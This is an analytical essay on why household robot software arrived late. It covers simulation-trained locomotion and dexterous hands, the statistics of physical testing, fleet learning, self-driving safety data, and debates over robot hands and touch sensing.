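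ANYmal's policy took under four minutes to train for flat ground and under twenty for rough ground. Comparable earlier projects had taken between 12 and 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues copied the policy to a real ANYmal, and it walked up and down stairs. However, the real robot's map of the ground was much worse than the simulated one, and they had to limit the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second.

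In those twenty minutes the copies did about 34 days' worth of walking. A computer a thousand times slower could have done the same in two weeks, if anyone had had the program. So hardware good enough to train this policy probably existed well before 2021, and even in this very favourable case the software came some years later. Faster chips did help researchers improve the method, since a team that can train a policy in twenty minutes can try many variations. Rudin and colleagues used their many training runs to reduce the set-up to its essentials.

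### Champions and sprinters

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to racing drones, which human pilots steer at over 100 km/h using video from an onboard camera. The system, Swift, learned to fly a track in 50 minutes on one workstation. It then raced three human champions who had been given a week to practise on the same track. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

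Swift still needed about 50 seconds of real data. A first version of the policy flew the real track, and the researchers measured how far the drone's motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulated ones. They built those errors into the simulator and trained the policy a little longer. In simulated tests with realistic errors, a rival policy trained with random variation could not finish a lap. Swift had the advantage of the measurements in that comparison, but it was still the only reliable system when the researchers gave its rivals the same model of the position errors. The measurements also limit Swift to one drone and one track, and a change in lighting can make it fail.

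Humanoids have meanwhile learned to run. In 2025, 21 of them started a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators guided them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The winner in April 2026, a robot made by the Chinese company Honor, navigated by itself and finished in 50:26, faster than the human record of 57:20.

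Sprinting improved just as fast. In August a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Before the final of the same games, the best time had already fallen to 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that the 400-metre time fell from 1 minute 28 seconds to 38 seconds in a single year.

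These times are a poor measure of what simulation contributed, because the news reports do not describe how the robots were trained, and better motors must have helped. Running fast on a flat track is also a narrow skill. The robot that finished in 9.39 seconds lost its balance and crashed just after the finish, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Rudin, who now runs Flexion Robotics, credits simulation and reinforcement learning with the rapid progress in walking, but in The TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* he argues that walking is still far from solved. One reason is that camera images make the step from simulation to reality much harder.

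Nvidia's SONIC is a program that controls a humanoid robot's whole body. Yuke Zhu, who leads the company's humanoid research, described it in a June 2026 talk, which Leiphone's *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* reproduces. During training, a simulated robot earns points for closely following recorded human movements. The team used 10,700 hours of recordings, a little over a year's worth, and 9,000 GPU-hours, which gave the simulated robots thousands of years of practice. At two to three dollars per GPU-hour, that much computing costs less than $30,000. SONIC now runs on a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1. Training still required human data, but computing power turned about a year of recordings into more than a thousand times as much practice.

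### Thirteen thousand years with a cube

OpenAI tried the same method on a robotic hand several years earlier, with far more computing power. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one turn or completed 50 turns.

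In simulation, the policy's median result was the full 50 turns. On the real hand it was 13, and a policy trained without random variation had a median of 0. With fixed physics, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice to master the block. When friction, masses, motor strength and gravity varied, it needed about 100 years, or 33 times as much practice, to do equally well, and training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. Random variation therefore let OpenAI make up for an inaccurate simulator by using more compute.

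A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same model of hand for the harder task of solving a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them. The team also automated the random variation. Training began in a single simulated world. The program then widened the range of a property, such as the cube's size, when the policy did well at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly there.

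Training took several months and gave the network about 13,000 years of simulated practice, using 64 GPUs to adjust the network and 920 other machines to run the simulation. The best policy then had ten trials on the real hand. In six of them it got through at least half of a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a cube that needs 15 face turns, and in two of those six it completed all 26 turns. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the policy relied on cameras for the angles, it completed half a scramble twice and never a full one.

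A full scramble takes 43 moves in a row, including flips of the whole cube. If the moves succeed or fail independently, finishing two times in ten means each move worked about 96 percent of the time. As with Figure's household robot, most single actions succeeded, but the long sequence usually failed.

The table compares the hand with the walking robot and the drone. A decision is one command from the policy, and the figures for the hand are based on an assumed rate of about 12 commands a second.

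| Skill | Decisions practised in simulation | Computers and training time | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on rough ground (2021) | 150 million | one GPU, under 20 minutes | climbs stairs, at up to 0.6 m/s |
| Racing a drone (2023) | 120 million | one workstation, about an hour | won 15 of 25 races against champions |
| Turning a block in the hand (2018) | about 40 billion | 8 GPUs and 384 other machines, 50 hours | median of 13 turns in a row |
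| Solving a Rubik's cube (2019) | about 5 trillion | 64 GPUs and 920 other machines, several months | 2 of 10 full scrambles |

The hand practised with its cube more than 30,000 times as much as ANYmal practised walking, and did worse.

The hand was still improving when OpenAI stopped, which a defender of the hardware claim could cite as evidence. On the cube, the average number of successful moves rose from about 4 after two weeks of training at reduced scale to 27 after months at full scale. On the older block task, the longest-trained policy reached a median of 42 turns on the real hand. The best cube policy could still turn faces when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although they hadn't trained it for either condition.

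OpenAI could also have afforded more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP for the block and 8.6 × 10^20 for the cube, excluding the physics simulation. The cube's training compute was about 4 percent of the frontier trend at the time. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, published the same year, used nearly 80 times as much compute as the cube, and GPT-3 used 360 times as much in 2020.

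But the hand's skills were fragile. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy again on their updated equipment, its median fell from 13 turns to 2. Hardware breakages were also a constant problem, and each repair could change the hand slightly.

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop robotics research, though it has since resumed it. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the decision on a podcast. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports him saying that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. Zaremba had since come to believe that pretraining, which means first training a model on a large stock of existing data, gives "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed in the team's approach and thought that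 a robotics company would have continued.

OpenAI's team complained of a shortage of data even though it had generated 13,000 years of it in simulation, because all of that data involved one hand and one toy. Computing power let the team repeat the task as often as it wanted but added very little variety. The data contained nothing about cups, zips or laundry, whereas a language model trained on the internet learns a little about almost everything.

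### Where a millimetre matters

Goldberg observes that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Contact with the objects is difficult to simulate.

When a robot holds a glass between two fingers, the glass stays put as long as the sideways force at each fingertip is no more than μN, where N is the force pressing finger and glass together and μ is the coefficient of friction. Near that limit, an error of a few percent in μ can decide whether the robot drops the glass. But μ depends on microscopic roughness and on any water or grease on the surface, which simulation alone can't determine. Small errors of position have similar effects, and Goldberg writes that less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it.

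Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid block's position and orientation, but a crumpled towel takes thousands, and each fold brings new parts of the cloth into contact. OpenAI's simulator avoided the problem by treating everything as rigid, including the hand's rubber fingertips. It also left out the hand's screw holes, which sometimes caught the edge of an object on the real robot.

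Touch sensors are difficult to simulate for similar reasons. The Shadow hand's fingertips measure the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, and this pressure also changes with the temperature and the weather. Andrychowicz and colleagues decided not to use these sensors. *DexMani* (2026) trains a policy in simulation to rotate objects with a robot hand, then uses it on a real hand without further training. It reduces touch to whether there is contact. A simulator can model contact correctly at this level of detail, but the policy gets no information about how hard the hand is pressing.

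More random variation can make up for some of these errors, as OpenAI showed, but not all of them. A policy that has to work for every plausible level of friction needs a grip on the glass that suits them all, and for a delicate task there may be no such grip. The policy then has to estimate the friction as it goes. OpenAI's policies did this to some extent, using a memory. After a policy had handled a block for five seconds, OpenAI could predict with 80 percent accuracy from the memory's contents whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Without the memory, the median number of turns on the real hand fell from 13 to about 3.

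### Rebuilding real scenes

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder nonetheless thinks simulation will supply the training that robots still lack. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first imitated text and then improved through reinforcement learning, the stage that now uses most of their training compute. Robot models have so far had mainly the imitation stage, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to keep correcting them by hand on every new task until they are reliable. He has "a high degree of confidence" in a method he calls real to sim to real, in which developers rebuild a real scene in an ordinary physics simulator, let the policy practise there and then return it to the real world.

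This plan avoids one weakness of OpenAI's project. The hand began with random movements and spent much of its 13,000 simulated years learning things that any recording of a person would have shown. A policy that usually succeeds at folding towels needs practice mainly on the cases where it fails. Swift is a small working example of the idea, since its developers measured the real drone, corrected the simulator and trained again.

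The comparison with language models is weaker than Vedder suggests. When a language model trains on mathematics, a computer can reproduce the exercises and check the answers perfectly. A rebuilt kitchen may have the right shapes and colours, but pictures of a pan don't show how heavy it is or how slippery its handle is. If the rebuilt scene gets contact wrong, training will reinforce the wrong grip.

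Somebody also has to write a scoring rule for each task. For walking, the rule mostly measures whether the robot goes where it should. Dexterous tasks often need more guidance. *From Simulation to Reality*, a University of California thesis, describes training tools that its author could adapt to six different robots within weeks. But the tools could not teach two-handed piano playing by scoring the playing alone, and experts also had to mark which finger should press each key.

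### Learned simulators

Other researchers train world models on video to predict what will happen, instead of writing down the physics themselves. In principle, these models can learn how cloth folds or sauce pours without anyone measuring friction.

Developers use world models either to generate artificial recordings for training another policy, as Nvidia did with Cosmos, or as policies themselves. Nvidia made DreamZero, an example of the second use, by training a video-generating model on robot recordings so that it produces movements along with video. The robot uses only the movements.

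According to Leiphone, recordings generated by DreamZero are almost as useful for training as real ones. If that is true in general, computing power can replace robot data. But the article gives no success rates or numbers of trials, so the claim is hard to assess.

Other models of this type have been measured better, with more modest results. Ma and colleagues' network, which also predicts video and movements together, still failed in about a third of its attempts on a real robot when the surroundings changed, and Dong and colleagues' networks predicted hands much better than the objects in them. So learned simulators, like the older kind, have trouble where the hand meets the object. They also need recordings to learn from. More computing power can get more out of those recordings, perhaps much more, but a world model trained without any recordings of zips is unlikely to predict correctly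 how one behaves.

For now, the best measured results in handling objects, such as those of Generalist AI and Figure, come from policies trained mainly on recordings. Nvidia's humanoids use both recordings and simulation. A network trained largely on recordings determines what the hands should do, and a controller trained in simulation keeps the body upright and moves the joints.

### What else separates legs from hands

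The contrast between walking and handling objects fits the version of the hardware claim in which computing power brings skill only where it can also supply the experience to learn from. With the same algorithm and similar chips, robots learned quickly where simulation was close enough to reality. However, legs and hands differ in other ways, some of which would have favoured legs even with a perfect simulator.

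Walking may be easier to learn. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a small four-legged robot to walk in a modest number of real-world trials, without a simulator. If walking takes so little practice, the success of learning it in simulation is weaker evidence for the power of compute than it first appears.

Like navigation, walking also tolerates more error. ANYmal's policy worked with friction that varied by a factor of two and a half. A badly placed foot usually does no harm, because the robot can recover on the next step.

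The number of objects probably matters most. A walking robot has one body, which engineers need to model only once, and a program can generate endless varieties of rough or steep ground from a few rules. A household robot has to handle hundreds of objects, and skill with one doesn't carry over easily to the next. After further training, OpenAI's block-turning policy managed a median of 5 turns with an eight-sided prism, compared with 13 for the block, and the team never got more than a few turns in a row with a ball. Cheap chips can give a robot a thousand years of practice with a simulated jar, but someone first has to find out how the real lid sticks so that the simulation can include it.

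## How much do slow physical experiments delay robot software?

To find out how real lids stick, a robot has to try opening real jars, and someone has to screw the lids back on. Faster computers don't shorten that work, and moving the arm faster tends to make it drop more things. If physical trials take up most of the time needed to improve a robot, cheaper computing will speed up the development of robot software only a little.

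### What chips cannot shorten

Developers improve a policy in a loop. They train a new version, run it on a robot, count the failures and decide what to change. Suppose training takes C hours and testing takes P hours. A computer k times as fast cuts the loop from C + P hours to C/k + P, so no computer can shorten it below P hours. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

In the 1970s, Moravec spent nearly all of each loop of computing and physical testing waiting for the computer. Today the two steps take closer to the same amount of time. The robot model LAP took about 50 hours to train. If testing such a model takes 14 hours, an infinitely fast computer would shorten the loop from about 64 hours to 14, making it less than five times as fast.

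Testing a robot takes longer than the robot's own movements. After each attempt, somebody has to crumple a towel again or scatter toys, and sometimes replace a broken part. Each new version of the software also needs its own trials, because training that improves one movement can make another worse.

### 430 trials to see five points

Chance affects every measured success rate, so developers need many trials to detect a small improvement. A standard formula gives the number of trials for each of two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂:

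n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. To distinguish success rates of 90 and 95 percent, the formula requires about 430 trials of each policy, which take about 14 hours per policy at two minutes a trial, including the reset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar figure of 356 trials for distinguishing 60 percent from 70 percent.

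| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each policy | Non-stop robot time per policy, at two minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | about 350 | 12 hours |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 | 14 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | about 4,700 | 6.5 days |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | about 47,000 | 65 days |

The better a robot gets, the longer it takes to show that it has improved. When the failure rate is ten times lower, it takes about ten times as many trials to show that a new version has halved it.

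A buyer may care less about comparisons than about whether the robot works 99.9 percent of the time. To support that claim, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts on average has only a 5 percent chance of succeeding that many times in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At two minutes each, those trials take 100 hours. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

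Few researchers run anything like this many trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) puts the usual number at 20 to 30 real trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts it at 10 to 60. With ten trials, a measured success rate near 90 percent is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, cites an example in which one policy scores 18 points higher than another after twenty trials each. The lower-scoring policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

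Laboratories that rely on small tests will therefore sometimes drop a good idea or spend a year building on a bad one. Testers need about 45 percent fewer trials if they record how far the robot got and not just whether it finished, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. In one case, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

### Google's grasping arms

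Google tried early on to overcome slow trials by running many robots at once. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 arms for two months and collected more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. They used this data to train a network to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. The arms started out alike, but their fingers wore down unevenly. The researchers kept these differences in the data because the variation helped the network control an imperfect robot.

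Two years later, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used reinforcement learning to train a grasping policy on 580,000 grasps by seven robot arms. They chose a task that needed little human labor, since the arm dropped each object back into the bin and a program compared camera images to check that it had been holding something. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms alone at night and at weekends. The policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87 percent of the time, and 96 percent after 28,000 further attempts made while training continued. The 2016 method scored 78 percent on the same test with 900,000 grasps, so a better learning method had reduced the number of trials needed.

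The 580,000 grasps took about 800 robot-hours, or roughly five seconds each. Seven arms running non-stop could have made them in under five days, but Kalashnikov and colleagues collected them over four months, in a series of separate experiments. The arms were gathering this data only about 4 percent of the time. Even in a project famous for its huge number of physical trials, the trials took up little of the four months. Household chores are slower to test, because a robot cannot fold a towel in five seconds and the towel must be crumpled again before the next attempt.

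### The Toyota study

Reliable tests of robot policies take a lot of work. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (2025) tested whether a robot learns a new task better if it has first trained on many others. The institute pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them on single tasks, and compared them with policies trained on only one task. The people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing. They ran the policies in random order and used a picture laid over the camera view to set up the same starting scene for each.

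The team ran 1,800 such trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Pretrained models matched the single-task policies with a third to a fifth as many examples of the new task. When setting a breakfast table, a single-task policy trained on all the examples never finished the job, and a pretrained model trained on 15 percent of them did better. The advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the pretrained model, after fine-tuning, was clearly better than the single-task policies on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed details such as lighting and colours. Without fine-tuning, pretrained models were no better overall than single-task policies.

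Fine-tuning occasionally made performance worse. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down, the fine-tuned robot never left its starting position. The same model had done much better at this task before fine-tuning, and its other results gave no sign of the problem.

After the tests, the team found an error in how its program had scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the error's effect in simulation on a smaller scale. With 50 real trials per policy, task and condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a single task. Its samples were larger than most, and the team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

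Simulation let the Toyota team run 26 times as many trials as it could on real robots. Simulated trials are good for weeding out bad policies but less reliable for final evaluation, since every policy succeeded more often in reality than in the simulator on two of the tasks. On one of those tasks, the simulator seems to have stopped the attempts too soon. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one method of combining real and simulated trials reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when their results agree closely, but not at all when the results are unrelated.

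### Learning on the job

Robots can also learn from the trials themselves, so testing time doubles as practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does this. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If a movement brings the robot closer to finishing than that network predicted, the program labels the movement good. The policy then trains on all the movements with their labels, much as π0.7 later did with people's grades.

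For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team ran two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. The success rate rose above 90 percent after the first round, and after the second the robots folded 50 percent more items per hour than at the start. Attempts were limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most about four hours on each robot. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder. Each round had 960 attempts, more than a third of them with human corrections, and output fell after the first round before doubling after the second. In a separate test, two rounds of 600 attempts nearly eliminated one error, folding shirts with the collar facing down, and the robot then succeeded 97 percent of the time. People still had to reset the scene and judge the results.

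Others have since shared practice among more robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 robots doing eight jobs, including brewing tea and restocking groceries. The policy reached an average success rate of 95 percent, and the method typically needed only a few hours of real-world practice.

The largest experiment of this kind used 96 robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes how they packed phones, chargers and manuals into boxes 9,834 times in one working day. When a robot failed, a program searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure, and trained the shared policy more heavily on those moments. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had not taken part.

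The fleet logged 660 robot-hours that day, which would have taken one robot more than four months of working days. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average, usually a computer or a network connection. The other robots carried on, so the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of its time to faults.

These results strongly counter the complaint that physical trials are slow, but they depend on two conditions. The first is having enough robots. With 16 robots and the same hours per robot, success reached only 86.7 percent, and with eight it fell below the starting point. The second is starting with a policy that already works fairly well. Before the robots practised by themselves, demonstrations and human corrections had raised average success over five tasks from 36 to 81 percent.

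Testing more robots at once doesn't make each one wear out faster. Moravec wanted a commercial robot to run for six months without serious trouble. Running 180 robots for one day gives the same number of hours as running one for six months, but it doesn't show what happens to a gripper after six months of use.

### From Navlab to Waymo

Driving is the longest test of how much slow trials delay robot software. In July 1995, two researchers rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in the minivan Navlab 5, which steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98 percent, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015). (Moravec dated the trip to October and gave Washington as the starting point.) The researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the institute's *Navlab 5* page. That same year a German car, VaMP, drove more than 1,600 kilometres while automatically controlling both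 its steering and speed, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*.

Dean Pomerleau, one of the two in the minivan, recalled that they had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later, a car from the parts supplier Delphi crossed the United States and steered itself 99 percent of the time (Durbin, 2015, *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*). Drivers took over only in very tricky places, such as construction zones. Almost 28 years after Navlab's trip, Alphabet's driverless car company, Waymo (2023), reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel.

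A self-driving car that needs help for one mile in a hundred cannot drive without a person on board, and each of the situations in which it needs help is rare. If one of them occurs once in a million miles, ten test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year will encounter it about once every two years. Engineers can replay and vary the situation in simulation, but only after someone has encountered it or thought of it.

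Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving. Waymo reports that over about 271 million miles, its cars had 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95 percent reduction. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58, or one every 4.7 million miles. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 robot trials, a fleet must drive three times that distance without such a crash to show that its rate is lower. The table gives the required distance for three kinds of crash. The human rates for the first two come from Waymo's comparisons, and the third is one death per 80 to 100 million miles, roughly the American average.

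| Kind of crash | Human drivers have one about every | Crash-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 260,000 miles | 800,000 | under two days |
| With a serious injury | 4.7 million miles | 14 million | three and a half weeks |
| With a death | 80 to 100 million miles | 240 to 300 million | 14 to 17 months |

A single car averaging 30 miles an hour day and night would need about a thousand years to cover the distance in the last row, but Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. Any crash along the way raises the required distance. Strictly, so does any change to the software, because the earlier miles tested a different version.

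The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo counts 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police over about 50 million miles. In Austin, however, the rate was higher than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures are weak evidence about safety in other places.

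Rare situations still cause trouble at this scale. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Delphi's car had also failed to handle construction zones eleven years earlier. One Waymo car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, though it had offered them in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

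Even so, the need for more miles explains only the last part of the delay. Waymo went from its first million driverless miles to 271 million in under three and a half years. For most of the 28 years, no driving software was good enough to be worth testing over a hundred million miles. Navlab's program, for example, found the road in a camera image and chose a steering angle. It had no way to learn to understand a police officer's hand signals, even if a thousand Navlabs had driven millions of miles in 1995.

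### Years or decades?

Household robots have a similar history, with less at stake. In 2018, Google's seven arms, running non-stop, could have supplied in four days the 660 robot-hours that AgiBot logged in one. But Google lacked a policy that could already pack a phone four times out of five, and without one, no amount of extra robot time would have made practice as productive.

A team that needs a week to train and test each version of its software can still try about 50 versions a year, or 800 in the sixteen years since 2010. Testing is also affordable. If a person who resets the scene earns $25 an hour, 430 trials cost about $350 in wages. These figures make it unlikely that slow trials alone delayed a robot that takes out the garbage by more than fifteen years.

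The best argument for a longer delay is that the field used to be small. A few dozen groups, many with a single robot, could not run 430 trials for every idea, so they probably misjudged many ideas. Nobody has measured how much time this wasted. It could be several years, and the waste would have been worst when robotics had the least money.

Slow trials probably account for a few years of the delay so far, and they may matter more from now on, because raising a robot's success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent takes far more testing than raising it from 60 to 90 percent. Companies can sell a towel-folding robot before proving it is that reliable, because a badly folded towel hurts nobody, and then keep testing it in customers' homes. A heavy humanoid that works around small children can't be tested so casually, and its makers may need an amount of testing closer to Waymo's.

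How long that takes will depend largely on the cost of robots and of the people who look after them. 1X charges $20,000 for its humanoid NEO, so a fleet of 96 would cost about $1.9 million. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier training run would have cost in 2025, but cheaper chips would do little to reduce the fleet's cost.

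## Were algorithms, touch sensors or mechanical hands missing?

Household robots may also have been late because their bodies were too clumsy, or because nobody knew how to program them, even with ample computing power and recorded data. Tests by remote control can separate these two explanations. If a person can do a chore by steering a robot from another room, the robot's motors, joints and cameras are good enough for that chore, and it lacks the software to do it alone.

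### A person at the controls

Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007) wrote that everyday handling tasks would be too hard for the best robot bodies and brains of the day. A video from the following year suggests that the bodies were the smaller problem. In it, an engineer remotely steers a robot's every movement as it sweeps the floor, dusts the cabinets, unloads the dishwasher, opens a beer and hands it to a man on a couch. According to Gulf News' *Researchers quit Musk for robotics start-up*, the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel later played the clip in a speech to show that robot hardware was nimble enough and only needed software. Martin's *AI Offers Versatile General Robots on Horizon, Says Robotics Visionary* (2021) reports that he was making the same argument about home robots that year.

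Dusting is one of the four chores Moravec forecast for 2010, so a robot body could do at least some of this work two years before his date. The robot was probably PR1, a Stanford prototype. Stanford University's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of PR1 unloading a dishwasher, cleaning up a room and bringing a beer. The prototype cost $50,000, according to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*. Springs carried the weight of its arms, so the motors that moved them could be fairly weak and therefore safe. Each arm could hold about 12 pounds. Kenneth Salisbury, who led the project, thought mass production would cut the price to between $10,000 and $15,000. He also warned that it would be a while before anyone could simply tell a robot to do the dishes.

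Ciocarlie, Hsiao and colleagues, in *Mobile Manipulation Through An Assistive Home Robot*, show more precisely what the software could not do in the early 2010s. They worked with Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and controlled a computer mouse with his head and one thumb. Using only the mouse, he directed a two-armed robot called the PR2 to open doors and drawers in his home and fetch a towel from the kitchen. The robot could plan a path for its arm and work out how to grip an object. But it could pick out objects on its own only when they stood at least 3 centimetres apart on a flat surface. In a messier scene, the user could draw boxes around them. Evans contributed his ability to see what was there and decide what to do, but no manual skill.

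Remote control still looks clumsy on newer machines. In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched a remote operator run 1X's humanoid NEO. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, DroneXL (2025) reports. It took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled while closing the dishwasher, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). A year later, Figure's robot folded four towels by itself in a little over five minutes. The robots and the laundry were different, but programs now seem to work at roughly the pace of a remote operator.

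### What remote control leaves out

A failed or slow attempt by remote control proves little, because the controls may be at fault. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of command rate on ALOHA, a pair of robot arms that copy the movements of two smaller arms the operator moves by hand. Six students took an average of 20 seconds to thread a cable tie when the robot arms received 50 commands a second, and 33 seconds when they received five.

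A successful attempt can also mislead, because the operator has handled cups and cupboards all their life and can guess from a poor picture how a cup will tip. A program without that knowledge might need better cameras, or a sense of touch, to do the same job with the same arms. A short video doesn't show whether the robot can keep working for six months, or whether anyone can afford it. At $50,000 each, few laboratories could have bought enough PR1s to collect much data.

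The 2008 video shows that a robot body capable of several chores existed, but not that it was durable or cheap, or that a program could have done those chores with the same senses.

### The numbed fingertips

In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots still lack the hands and, above all, the sense of touch needed for dexterous work. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has a stake in the argument.

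Most robots still grip things between two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks writes that none has been strong and durable enough for industry. ALOHA, a remote-controlled robot system, suggests that the lack of such hands matters less than it seems to. Its operators used two-fingered grippers to thread cable ties, push a memory module into a computer's motherboard and juggle a ping-pong ball. The whole system cost under $20,000, while a remote-controlled pair of human-like hands cost at least $400,000. Zhao and colleagues found that some tasks, such as buttoning a dress shirt, were too hard for either the arms or the learning method.

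The argument that touch sensors were missing is harder to answer. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

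Brooks argues that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because people had already found out how to capture the right signal. Telephone companies had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, camera makers had done something similar for pictures, and people had long used writing to break language into pieces they could store and send. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch and replay it to someone else. He therefore thinks that projects that train humanoids on video, such as those of Figure and Tesla, collect the wrong data and also learn the wrong thing. They learn a policy, which turns what the robot senses now into its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

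The match videos support Brooks's argument less than they first appear to. The woman did light the match, and a household robot that took four times as long as a person would still be useful. She had also just lost her sense of touch after relying on it all her life, and a system that learned without touch might use its other senses better. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires. He added, surely correctly, that nobody can pull the right object out of a bag's inner pocket without touch.

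Another reader pointed out that sceptics once said much the same about language models, which had never seen or felt the things that words refer to. Brooks himself was surprised that the models managed without such experience. Their success makes it risky to rule out a method because an important signal is missing, though it doesn't show that video will be enough to teach robots to use their hands.

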